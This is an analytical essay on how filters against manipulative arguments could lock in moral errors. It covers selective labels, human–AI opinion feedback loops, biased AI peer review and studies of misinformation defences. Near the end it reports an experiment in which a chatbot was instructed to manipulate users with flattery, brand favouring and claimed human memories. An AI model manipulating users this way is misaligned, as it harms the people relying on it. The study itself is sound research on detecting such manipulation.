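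A blocked idea can return only if somebody remembers it or thinks of it again. One of MacAskill's examples of societies suppressing rival ideas is the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe, leaving nobody to argue that its ideas should be reconsidered. Ideas can also be lost without violence. If a filter keeps Tomas from ever seeing Ines's message and she dies the following year, it could be a long time before another philosopher spends twenty years on personal identity and reaches the same conclusion.

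People can also deliberately make a block impossible to revise. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) gives the example of the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of preventing civil war. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and ruled out any later amendment to change that. It never took effect because too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have turned out to be wrong. Likewise, people who are confident in a filter should still object if it blocks arguments for changing the filter.

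MacAskill's AGI-enforced constitution would be harder to change than any constitutional amendment. As the AGI learned and changed, its operators would reload the original version to check that its successors still had the same goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. If such a system also screened arguments, it could keep repeating its first mistakes for as long as it ran.

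So a false positive can be as permanent as a false negative. The OECD makes a similar point about cost–benefit analysis, noting that both the damage a policy is meant to prevent and the costs of the policy itself may be irreversible. Investment in a fishing fleet, for example, is hard to reverse because the fleet has little use except fishing. Forethought's *AGI and lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in broadly enough to cover both mistakes. It counts a feature of the world as locked in when people had been notably uncertain about its long-run outcome and far fewer outcomes are now likely. A doctrine that nobody can dislodge meets this definition, as does a filter that makes it nearly certain that a society will never accept a particular truth.

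One way to avoid making mistakes permanent would be to let AI systems revise their values. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that most high-stakes decisions should go to well-tested AI systems whose values shift in response to moral arguments, and that this would be much better than locking in present values. Such systems might eventually accept an idea that their first version rejected. They could also be persuaded by a bad argument, so somebody would still have to decide which arguments to show them.

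### What repeated review can recover

The obvious way to make false positives reversible is to review blocked arguments. In the society with 1,000 arguments about its pledge, the stricter filter blocks 83 percent of the 20 sound ones. Suppose the society gives each blocked argument up to ten hearings, including the first, and admits the argument if it passes any of them.

If the filter's mistakes are independent from one review to the next, the chance that a sound argument fails all ten reviews is 0.83^10, or about 16 percent. The society therefore admits about 17 of its 20 sound arguments. It also admits about 16 of the 980 bad ones, compared with about 2 after a single review. If blocking a sound argument is 49 times as harmful as admitting a bad one, the total harm falls from about 813 units to about 170, which is also less than the 311 units from one review at the more lenient threshold.

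If every review repeats the same mistake, ten reviews admit no more sound arguments than one does. This is likely when the same software scores the same text, or when the reviewers all hold the belief that the argument challenges. Reloading the original AGI as a check would guarantee that the mistake is repeated. Real reviews would probably fall between fully repeated and fully independent mistakes. If half the variation in scores among sound arguments comes from features that never change, such as an alarming conclusion, and the other half varies independently from one review to the next, ten reviews admit about 57 percent of sound arguments.

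Transformative ideas do worse than other sound arguments if, as assumed earlier, they look more suspicious. The strict filter then blocks 97 percent of them, and even ten fully independent reviews admit only about a quarter. They are blocked because they are far from what people already believe, and a new reviewer will notice this just as the last one did. Another review may not help much until the surrounding beliefs change.

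The society also can't make up for a poor filter by reviewing arguments indefinitely. A bad argument has only about a 0.16 percent chance of passing any one review. But if the society reviews it every year for the thousand years of the pledge, and the mistakes are independent, the argument has about an 80 percent chance of passing at least once. The society would then admit about 780 of the 980 bad arguments. If admitting one can do permanent damage, accepting an argument after a single pass is far too lenient over such a long period.

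Reviewers could instead judge an argument by the average of all its scores. With ten independent scores, d′ rises from 2 to about 6.3, and reviewers using the best threshold would make almost no mistakes of either kind. An improvement this large is a reason to doubt that ten reviews of a philosophical argument would ever be so independent. Averaging reduces random errors in the scores, but it doesn't reduce a prejudice that all ten reviewers share.

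### Wrongs that continue in the meantime

The example counts the harm of holding back a sound idea as 1 unit, which may be much too low if the idea would have ended a great wrong. Williams argues that such a wrong is probably going on now without most people recognising it. He calls it a moral catastrophe, meaning serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility.

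He has two arguments for this. One is that nearly every past society had horrific moral blind spots, and people in them felt much as people do today. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they kept slaves and crucified people. The other is that a society can go wrong in many ways, including over who has moral standing, how to punish, and what rich countries owe the poor. Suppose a society is 95 percent confident that it has avoided catastrophe on each of 15 independent questions. The probability that it is right about all of them is 0.95^15, or about 46 percent, so it is probably committing at least one catastrophic wrong.

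Williams considers these figures conservative, partly because some mistakes exclude each other. For example, a society can't punish the same crimes both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 possible mistakes excluded one another, the chance that the society was making one of them would be 75 percent. However, the same people reached these judgements by the same methods, so the judgements may tend to be right or wrong together. If they always were, the chance of any mistake would be only 5 percent. The calculation shows how someone can be confident about each practice and still seriously doubt that all of them are right, but it doesn't establish how much doubt is justified. The historical argument seems stronger, at least for readers who share Williams's assumption that there are moral truths.

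Williams rejects doing as little as possible until society knows more, because some of society's wrongs may be failures to help, and because such a cautious society learns nothing that would let its children do better. He wants people to treat intellectual progress as urgent enough to justify sacrifices on the scale of those made in a war. He also wants them to save resources and avoid commitments that would be hard to change, such as building a town that people can get around only by car.

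The length of the wait then matters a good deal. Suppose the 10 units that a sound idea brings arrive evenly over a century, so that each year of delay loses 0.1. A review after ten years loses the 1 unit assumed so far. For the idea that is 95 percent likely to be sound, holding it for review is better than admitting it now only if the review comes within about 53 years. For the 80 percent idea, admitting it now has a value of −12 however long the review would take, so no delay is long enough to justify skipping the review, though an earlier review would lose less of the benefit if the idea is sound.

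MacAskill's remark that 10,000 years is almost nothing applies to delay in settling the galaxy, since that is only 0.001 percent of a future that lasts a billion years. But Williams puts his possible catastrophes at roughly a million victims a year, which comes to ten billion people over 10,000 years. Postponing irreversible decisions does not help those victims. An argument for ending a current wrong therefore deserves a faster hearing than an argument for settling the galaxy, especially as people can usually resume a practice they have stopped.

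Williams also wants legislatures to add sunset clauses to their policies, so that a policy lapses unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it. He contrasts this with Prohibition, which later majorities could not repeal by an ordinary vote because it was in the American constitution. A sunset clause on a filter against manipulative arguments would at least require a vote to renew it, though the voters would know much more about the arguments it had let through than about those it had blocked.

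### Whether the pause would ever end

Hanson thinks that a long pause would need something like a world government, far more intrusive than anything required to prevent nuclear war, and that people might never end it. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that if ending the pause requires a strong consensus, a small group can veto every proposal to move on. Suppose twelve delegates must all agree, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a sound case for ending the pause. The chance that they all accept it is about 28 percent, so a rule meant to prevent a rash decision would probably block a good one.

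Hanson guesses that supporters of the long reflection don't talk enough to social scientists. One participant in the discussion in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thought the real disagreement was about values, since Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present human standards. That may be right, but someone who cares a great deal about those standards has just as much reason to worry about the veto, because a society that never ends its pause never builds the future it was reflecting on.

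The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry reports an objection from Hanson and Felix Stocker that making humanity safe may itself require irreversible decisions of the kind the reflection was supposed to inform. It describes an inescapable trade-off between reducing the risk of catastrophe and keeping moral options open. One example would be a world government strong enough to hold everyone to the pledge, which the society would have to set up before it had done its thinking.

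*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* questions the quality of later reviews. Without economic growth, it argues, people can gain only if others lose, and they use moral appeals to compete for resources. Reviewers who grew up with that competition might be worse at judging an argument than the people who first blocked it, so waiting would have less value, or none. The essay recommends reflecting while growth and space settlement continue. That would preserve the discipline it thinks growth provides, but would give up the option of not settling space. Ord's narrower pause answers part of the objection while giving up less.

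In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests a way to begin without enforcing a pause for centuries. He imagines that the country leading in AI pauses its most advanced development for one month. By the end of the month, its leaders may see that they need another, and later several more. Alternatively, a worldwide convention could spend a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year, and then renegotiate it. People would use everything they had learned so far each time they decided to continue, and nobody would have to agree at the start to a pause lasting thousands of years.

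This answers Hanson's worry about the initial commitment better than his worry about the end. MacAskill presents the idea as the benign version of lock-in escape velocity, but the benign and harmful versions work by the same steps. A society that extends its pause because it still has open questions could look to its own members much like one that has become attached to pausing.

He leaves open how long the process would take. It might take months, or thousands of years if people insist on reflecting for themselves instead of deferring to AI advisers. In a November 2026 Forethought essay, Stefan Torges argues that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". If that is right, better AI will not shorten the wait for ideas that people can accept only after they have changed. Renewing a block every month would make it look provisional, but twelve reviews in a year might be worth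 little more than one, because the same people would probably be using the same filter each time.

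## How filtering changes which ideas are offered and learned from

The calculations so far assume that a filter doesn't affect which arguments reach it. But people who know about a filter will consider it before they speak, and its designers will learn from what it lets through. Over a thousand-year pledge, these responses could do more damage than any single wrong decision, because they can make later wrong decisions more likely.

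### Ideas that people keep to themselves

Ines's assistant warns her about Tomas's filter and, as Dai imagined, also tells her how much the message would raise her risk of being blocked, now or later. She has plenty of other things to say to Tomas and doesn't want to lose touch with him, so she may well talk about something else. Dai concluded that humanity's moral progress would then depend more on what filters predict and let through than on what people think.

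The filter has blocked nothing here, and it might have let the message through. Someone who checked all its decisions would find no mistake.

Ines's silence also affects how the filter treats the next person. The filter originally used a 1 in 10,000 chance that an honest Ines would send such a message, which made capture slightly more likely than not. Suppose that warnings persuade nine out of ten honest people with such thoughts to keep quiet, while attackers carry on as before. The honest rate falls to 1 in 100,000, so the same message becomes ten times stronger as evidence of capture, and the probability of capture rises to 91 percent. That estimate is correct, because most of the honest messages have disappeared. A filter can therefore become harsher towards new ideas even if its threshold stays the same and its estimates remain as accurate as before.

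This depends on attackers being harder to discourage than honest people. They probably are, since an attacker with many stolen identities loses little when a filter blocks one, while Ines has only one reputation. Christiano imagined a partial remedy in which people who wanted his attention would usually put down a deposit or accept legal liability for effects he would judge harmful on reflection. Attacks would then cost money even if he noticed them late. Honest senders would have less to fear from this, but someone with an upsetting idea would still have to trust the reader to reflect well.

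People can censor themselves even without a shared filter. Ines only has to expect that the people she writes to use filters. If those filters differ, she can look for a friend with a lenient one, but if nearly everyone uses the same two or three products, she may not find one.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a problem with software that courts use to predict how defendants will behave. A court finds out whether a defendant returns and whether they commit another crime only if a judge releases them before trial. The software can therefore learn only from people whom earlier judges released.

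Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where a label is a recorded outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in 2017, and compares it to verification bias in medicine. A new diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for a definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation on social media among the affected fields.

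Suppose the society with 1,000 arguments about its pledge uses a threshold of 1, and later learns which of the arguments it admitted were sound. The second assumption is optimistic, since people may dispute for centuries whether they were right to accept an argument about promises. The table gives two possibilities for what happened to the rest.

| | If the filter is good | If the filter is poor |
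|---|---|---|
| Admitted and sound | 17 | 17 |
| Admitted and bad | 156 | 156 |
| Blocked and sound | 3 | 303 |
| Blocked and bad | 824 | 524 |
| Share of sound arguments blocked | 15% | 95% |

The filter's operators know the figures in the first two rows and that the filter blocked 827 arguments. These figures are the same in both columns, so the operators can't tell from the outcomes they have recorded whether the filter blocks 15 percent of sound arguments or 95 percent.

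The operators will also receive one-sided complaints. When an admitted argument does harm, someone will blame them, but hardly anyone will complain about a sound argument they never heard. Suppose the operators of the good filter respond to the complaints by lowering its threshold to −0.95. About 3 of every 5 arguments they admit are now sound, compared with 17 of 173 before. The filter has improved by every measure available to them, but the society now hears about 3 of its 20 sound arguments instead of 17.

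Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the cases that most resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often can't deal with selective labels, even when the records contain everything relevant. One difficulty is that if a filter blocks every argument of some kind, there are no admitted cases of that kind to give more weight to. Their approach uses cases on which experts consistently agree. That may be sensible for patients and defendants, but experts would consistently reject a transformative idea as well as a bad argument, so their agreement couldn't be used to tell the two apart.

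Personal filters have the same gap, but other people can partly fill it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that an outcome left unobserved under one decision-maker might have been observed under another. If Tomas's filter blocks Ines and his neighbour's filter doesn't, what happens to the neighbour is some evidence about what Tomas missed. A single filter for the whole society removes that comparison. Its operators would learn about blocked arguments only if they deliberately let some through, for example in an audit.

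### Learning from a filtered record

The designers of the next filter will take their examples of honest discussion from discussion that the last filter shaped. Suppose one essay in a hundred about promises takes Ines's side, the filter blocks half of those in each generation, and the next generation of writers repeats the positions it has read in the same proportions. After ten generations, only about one essay in 100,000 would take her side. Real writers also think for themselves, so the position wouldn't disappear this predictably. But a filter trained on the later essays would have very few examples of honest people holding it.

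People could do something similar to AI systems that give moral advice. On a Forethought podcast, Bentham's Bulldog discussed how rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a feedback loop between people and language models. The models learn opinions from people and repeat them to people, who take the repetition as independent support. This loop doesn't involve blocking arguments, but a filter that learns from public opinion and then controls what the public reads would create much the same loop.

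In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. At every step each of them takes a noisy measurement. The AI also hears everyone's current estimate, and everyone hears the AI's. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. People don't realise that the AI's estimate already contains their earlier opinions, so they count those opinions again. Each round trip multiplies the weight of an old opinion by

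(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges to the truth with probability 1. If it is more than 1, that probability is zero. At 1.1, for example, a hundred round trips multiply the weight of the earliest measurements nearly 14,000 times, while new measurements arrive no faster than before. The group becomes certain of an answer that depends mostly on its first few errors. Qiu and colleagues simulated this case 15 times, and the group settled on a false value every time.

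With 100 people and one AI, the theorem's condition is met if both levels of trust exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues consider that a weak condition, but they note that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion also work against lock-in. The theorem rules out only convergence to the exact truth, so a group with good early measurements could lock in an answer that is very slightly wrong. Anyone who knew where the AI's opinions came from could also discount them.

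By Qiu and colleagues' own formula, echo chambers would need much more trust to form if everyone had a personalised model, although they think such models would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. With one person and one AI, the product λ₁ × λ₂ must exceed 1, so at least one of them has to trust the other more than itself. A system that learns from everybody needs only a little trust from each person. Personal filters would still form one large feedback loop if their makers trained them all on the same public record.

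They also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people and an authority for them to consult. The people believed the authority was an expert, though it only summarised their own opinions. On each of four subjects from an online debating forum, opinion converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers had set how much the simulated people trusted the authority, and the people received no new evidence that could have corrected them.

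The third kind of evidence came from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards all three times a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts if each version has learned from more recent human opinions. Among the most active 1 percent of users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

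Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops happened and call their evidence preliminary, which seems right. Three dates are very few, and people who write about a narrower range of ideas haven't necessarily changed their beliefs, let alone adopted false ones. The mathematics shows how such a loop could trap a society, but the usage data are only weak evidence that this has begun to happen.

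Some researchers suggest that science could follow whatever path language models favour if authors and reviewers both use them. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested models on 40 research questions from papers that a conference had just accepted, all of which appeared after the models were trained. When asked for a yes-or-no judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly called 98 percent of the questions unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers. Typically, models conceded that a question was open but described related work as having answered most of it. All six leading systems had a gap between their yes-or-no judgements and their ordinary answers, and across 22 models the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps.

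The most similar earlier paper seems to cause the hedging. In a test on other open questions, Zyskind replaced that paper with one that shared only the topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61 to 33 percent. The models can usually identify the question as open, so the fault is fairly easy to fix. Building the answer from Astra's own judgement and its separate checks of the cited papers raised its rate of plain answers from 8 to 95 percent. It is less clear how much harm the hedging does. Zyskind had AI models read the answers and advise on the project, and they almost never recommended dropping it. But they recommended explaining what was new about it 84 percent of the time after an unclear answer, compared with 23 percent after a clear one.

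Older models often did not discuss novelty. In *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025), the best of eight models recovered about 11 percent of what human reviewers had raised about novelty, while all eight recovered more than 98 percent of what the reviewers had raised about validity. A model that reviews this way might not reject a new idea, but it would give the idea little credit for being new.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that language models gave systematically higher ratings than human reviewers, so AI reviewers aren't harsh in general. Their more consistent fault is a preference for certain ways of writing. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written proposals similar scores, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written ones 4.47 on average and the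 human-written ones 3.59. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that AI referees marked papers down for cautious wording and took off 0.72 points on average when a paper named a less prestigious institution. Authors who want to satisfy such referees will learn to sound confident or have an AI write for them, and later models will train on the resulting text.

A filter that blocked unfamiliar text would make a different mistake by removing some of the best ideas along with some of the worst. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) studied more than two million papers published soon after the training of five language models. They measured each abstract's perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. Papers with the highest perplexity were unusually common among both the most celebrated work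 and the most discounted.

In the humanities, Zhang and Evans found that the least surprising work was the most celebrated. Surprising ideas may usually be worse in those fields, or the fields may reward conformity, and we can't tell which from citations. This uncertainty matters for a long reflection, because its arguments will resemble philosophy more than chemistry. Citation records also have selective labels, because nobody can cite a paper that every editor rejected.

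Novelty is also a poor guide to which ideas a society most needs to protect. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found that novel papers tend to be less disruptive, meaning roughly that later researchers are less likely to cite them instead of the work they built on. An AI reviewer could treat novel papers much more fairly and still miss the few papers that overturn a field.

### Proposals to loosen the filter

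Dai thought that a society could fail permanently if its first filters were not good enough. People would need to work together to improve them, but they could no longer tell whether someone who suggested a change wanted a better filter or was trying to weaken their defences.

It would be reasonable to suspect requests to loosen the filter. Suppose there are fifty attackers, each with a different aim, and one honest advocate for each aim. One attacker and one advocate write about promises, so a message about promises is equally likely to come from either. But all fifty attackers would gain from a looser filter. If they all ask for one, and so does a single honest reformer, the odds are 50 to 1 that any given request is an attack. The reformer will also struggle to show that the filter is too strict, because the best evidence would be sound arguments that it has blocked.

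People may also ask for this kind of protection themselves. Dai feared that in a volatile world people would fix their current values in an AI, or ask their AI systems to guard them against value drift when they can't tell drift from philosophical progress. Suppose Tomas gives that instruction the day before Ines writes to him. His AI can estimate how much her message would change his views, but not whether the change would bring him closer to the truth, so the obvious way to obey is to block the message. If he later wants to withdraw the instruction, the AI may treat that wish as drift too.

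So even a filter that serves only one person can resist revision. A shared filter is worse because it applies to people who never chose it, whereas Tomas's children could give their own AI systems a different instruction.

Dai also feared that people would lose the ability to reason their way to philosophical truths, either because AI-powered propaganda drove them mad or because they came to rely on AI advisers that were extremely convincing but bad at philosophy. He therefore wasn't arguing against protecting people.

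Christiano agreed that a protected civilisation might fail to develop in the way it wanted, and that it might have to decide which changes to count as undesirable drift. But he thought this was largely a separate problem from alignment. He wanted a society that was free to develop in its own way and kept control of its decisions, which he thought was less likely to lock in a wrong answer than building an AI meant to reach the right conclusions about everything.

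He also thought Dai's problem was less pressing during the short, dangerous period he had in mind, because he wanted people to postpone moral deliberation until that period was over. If hardly anyone is trying to make moral progress in the meantime, filters can't distort it much. He was mainly unsure whether people would really stop deliberating. They might go on arguing on the internet and tell their AI systems not to protect them from any manipulation that resulted. He was less concerned about whether communities could regain trust in one another afterwards.

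Christiano worried that some people would refuse protection, but their refusal would have some advantages. Some unfiltered discussion would continue, and everyone else could see what happened to people who heard the blocked arguments. However, those people might not keep much influence. Christiano expected the most easily manipulated people to "drop out" of shaping the future during this period, though he thought many would return later. If people who had switched off their protection were among those who dropped out, people with strict filters would make most of the decisions in the meantime.

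Deliberation can't stay postponed during a long reflection, because that is when it is supposed to resume. By then, the filters would have learned from years in which few honest people changed their minds about morality, so the first honest people to change theirs during the reflection would look very much like attackers.

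## What experiments show about defences against persuasion

Researchers who test a defence against misleading claims often count how many of those claims people stop believing. That count rises when people get better at telling true claims from false ones, but it also rises when they believe less of everything.

Suppose a reader sees 100 false headlines and 100 true ones, and rejects 60 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones. After some training, she rejects 75 of the false ones. If she still rejects only 20 true ones, she has become better at telling true headlines from false ones. But if she now rejects 34 true ones, then under the bell-curve model used for filters, she is no better at telling them apart and has only become more suspicious.

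The effect of the extra suspicion depends on how much of what she reads is false or badly argued. In a feed of 100 stories, 5 of them false, it would prevent less than one false belief and make her reject about 13 more true stories. Among the 1,000 arguments about the pledge, 980 of them bad, it would make her reject about 147 more bad arguments and about 3 more sound ones.

### Training people to recognise misleading techniques

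The best-known training is inoculation. People see weakened examples of misleading techniques in the hope that they will resist the real ones later, as a vaccinated body resists a virus. In Bad News, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, players produce fake news and try to gain followers without losing credibility. The game teaches six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. People have played it more than a million times. The British Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization support Go Viral!, a five-minute version about COVID-19.

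Early papers reported that players trusted false headlines less after the game. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed the data from five of these papers. One paper had not reported people's ratings of true news, and another had left them out of its main analysis. The reanalysis used the area under the ROC curve to measure discrimination, meaning how well people told true news from false. It measured strictness with an index from −1 to 1 that rises as people call more items false, whether or not they are.

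| Study and group | People | Area before | Area after | Strictness before | Strictness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News (2019), players | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News (2020), players | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Bad News (2020), control group | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Bad News (2021, first experiment), players | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
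| Bad News (2021, first experiment), control group | 60 | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Go Viral! (2021, second study), players | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Go Viral! (2021, second study), control group | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

In all of these studies, players became clearly stricter, but their discrimination improved slightly or not at all. The Go Viral! players gained 0.03, but people who hadn't played gained 0.02, so most of the improvement probably came from something else, such as practice at the task. The 2019 study had no control group, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

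Four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the 2020 experiment, as Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*. The original had tested people on 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, too few to show much about trust in true news. The students used 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. Across the four replications, with 353 participants in total, players' belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true tweets fell by 0.51. One team found a larger drop for false tweets than for true ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The combined results were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on people's ability to tell true tweets from false ones as if it had one.

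Other defences can have the same side effect. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford cites an experiment by Hoes and colleagues (2024) as independent support for the critics of inoculation. It involved 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Except for a control group, everyone saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news or reports about misinformation. There were two versions of each kind of post. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones.

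In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in the false claims, and four reduced belief in the true ones. In Poland, only the two fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims, while four versions reduced belief in the true ones. No version had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The researchers also measured how much more accurate people thought the true claims were than the false ones. Only the fact-checks in the United States widened this gap, and one version of the news reports narrowed it in Poland. A week later, all the effects in the United States had disappeared.

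The experiment is good evidence that warning people about misinformation can make them doubt true claims, but it provides little evidence about whether Bad News does, because none of the six versions tested was an inoculation game. It also suggests that correcting a particular claim is safer than giving a general warning. The American fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by about 0.35 points on a four-point scale, and even the version that reduced belief in true claims more did so by only about 0.11 points.

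### Why the pooled studies disagree

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about inoculation in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general.

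A preprint that pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they accepted as true without making them better at telling true from false. Feedback and reminders to think about accuracy had no significant effect on either. Only financial incentives improved discrimination without changing how strict people were. If the money rewarded correct answers, people could already judge better than they usually bothered to.

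Both pooled analyses are large and separate discrimination from strictness, so something else must explain why their results conflict. One possible explanation is who ran the experiments. Sander van der Linden helped to create Bad News and co-wrote the favourable analysis. Stafford points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. He praises the group for sharing its data and code and for registering its plans in advance, and says the result moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. But pooling the experiments wouldn't remove any flaw they share.

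Stafford doesn't claim to know of such a flaw. The critics are also a fairly small group, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham co-wrote both the first reanalysis and one of the main follow-up studies. The students in Victoria are a useful exception because they belonged to neither side.

The choice of headlines may matter more than who chose them. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham explain that the researchers in the 2019 study had made up the false headlines, so nobody could have known for certain that they were false. The true headlines had received so much coverage that many people would have had no doubt about them, and their ratings were close to the maximum before anyone played the game. Someone who remembers an event will still believe it happened, however suspicious they become. In such a test, a general rise in suspicion lowers belief mainly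 in the false headlines, which looks like a better ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

This can't explain the strongest result in favour of the game, because the true headlines in that study left room for doubt. Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 people recruited through Indian universities and found that discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, so discrimination may have improved only because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination or strictness overall.

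However, their result doesn't show that easier headlines caused the original improvement. If they had, the people who saw the headlines in the original order should have improved again, but they became stricter without getting significantly better at discriminating. There were only about 75 of them, but that should have been enough to detect an effect as large as the original. The difference in results may have more to do with who took part or how the researchers supervised them.

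Seabrooke and colleagues also list 14 experiments on Bad News. Six found a significant improvement in discrimination for at least one group or set of headlines, but apart from the Indian result, no improvement exceeded 0.19 standard deviations. In an experiment by Leder and colleagues (2024), 882 players became better at discriminating and slightly less suspicious, both desirable results. An experiment with 100 people could easily miss improvements this small, even if a pool of 37,000 confirmed them. So part of the dispute may be about whether a real but small effect is worth having.

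The two sides may also be measuring different skills. The game trains people to spot manipulative techniques. A false headline written to display one of those techniques is a fair test of that training, but a poor test of whether people can recognise false news that uses none of them or true news that uses several. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies, with 7,286 participants in total, on inoculation against emotional manipulation. Participants got better at identifying the manipulation, but they got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

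A third pooled analysis is still in progress. In their June 2025 slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay concluded from 13 experiments with 18,654 people that it was not yet clear whether such defences help people tell true information from false or just make them more sceptical. The experiments so far covered warnings, labels and media literacy lessons, but neither Go Viral! nor Bad News.

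Inoculation probably makes people somewhat better at noticing the techniques they have learned about. It is much less certain that they get better at recognising what is true, and several experiments found that they also came to distrust true claims. A society that relied on this training would need to test it on convincing true claims as well as on obvious falsehoods.

### Fact-checks written by a language model

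People can also have an AI model judge claims for them. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 check 40 political headlines, half of them true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, or 90 percent, and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about the remaining 13. Counting only the false headlines it caught would therefore miss how rarely it identified true ones.

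The researchers then showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Discernment is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to look at ChatGPT's verdicts than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points.

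ChatGPT's mistakes and uncertainty made some beliefs less accurate. When it called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, though there were only two such headlines. Perhaps people expected ChatGPT to catch anything false, and took its uncertainty as a sign that the headline might be true. If so, a filter that labels doubtful arguments "unsure" may make people more likely to believe them, even if its designers intend the label to be neutral.

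The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by almost 16 points and hardly changed belief in false ones. Belief in true headlines had plenty of room to rise because people tend to be too sceptical to begin with. In their earlier review, Pfänder and Altay found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A defence that only adds suspicion makes this excessive scepticism worse.

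ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and current models would surely mislabel far fewer headlines, but people may be no better at noticing the mistakes that remain. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention a later experiment in which live fact-checking cues improved people's judgement of what was true, but faulty cues led them away from accurate information. With moral arguments, no fact-check would show afterwards that the cue had been faulty.

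### Warnings during a conversation

AI Watchdog is a prototype that monitors someone's conversation with a chatbot and warns them about manipulation. An animated dog barks when a separate language model detects one of five tactics, such as flattery, favouring a brand or claiming to have human memories. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it with 150 Americans, who planned a trip to Paris and then researched a presentation about social media. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be manipulative in 10 of its 28 replies.

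The experiment had five groups of 30 people. The group with no protection followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7 percent of the time, and the group that saw warnings they could dismiss followed them 53.7 percent of the time. The group that had to write a reply to each warning before going on followed them 63 percent of the time, and the two groups that had learned about the tactics beforehand did so about 60 percent of the time. None of these last three groups differed significantly from the group with no protection.

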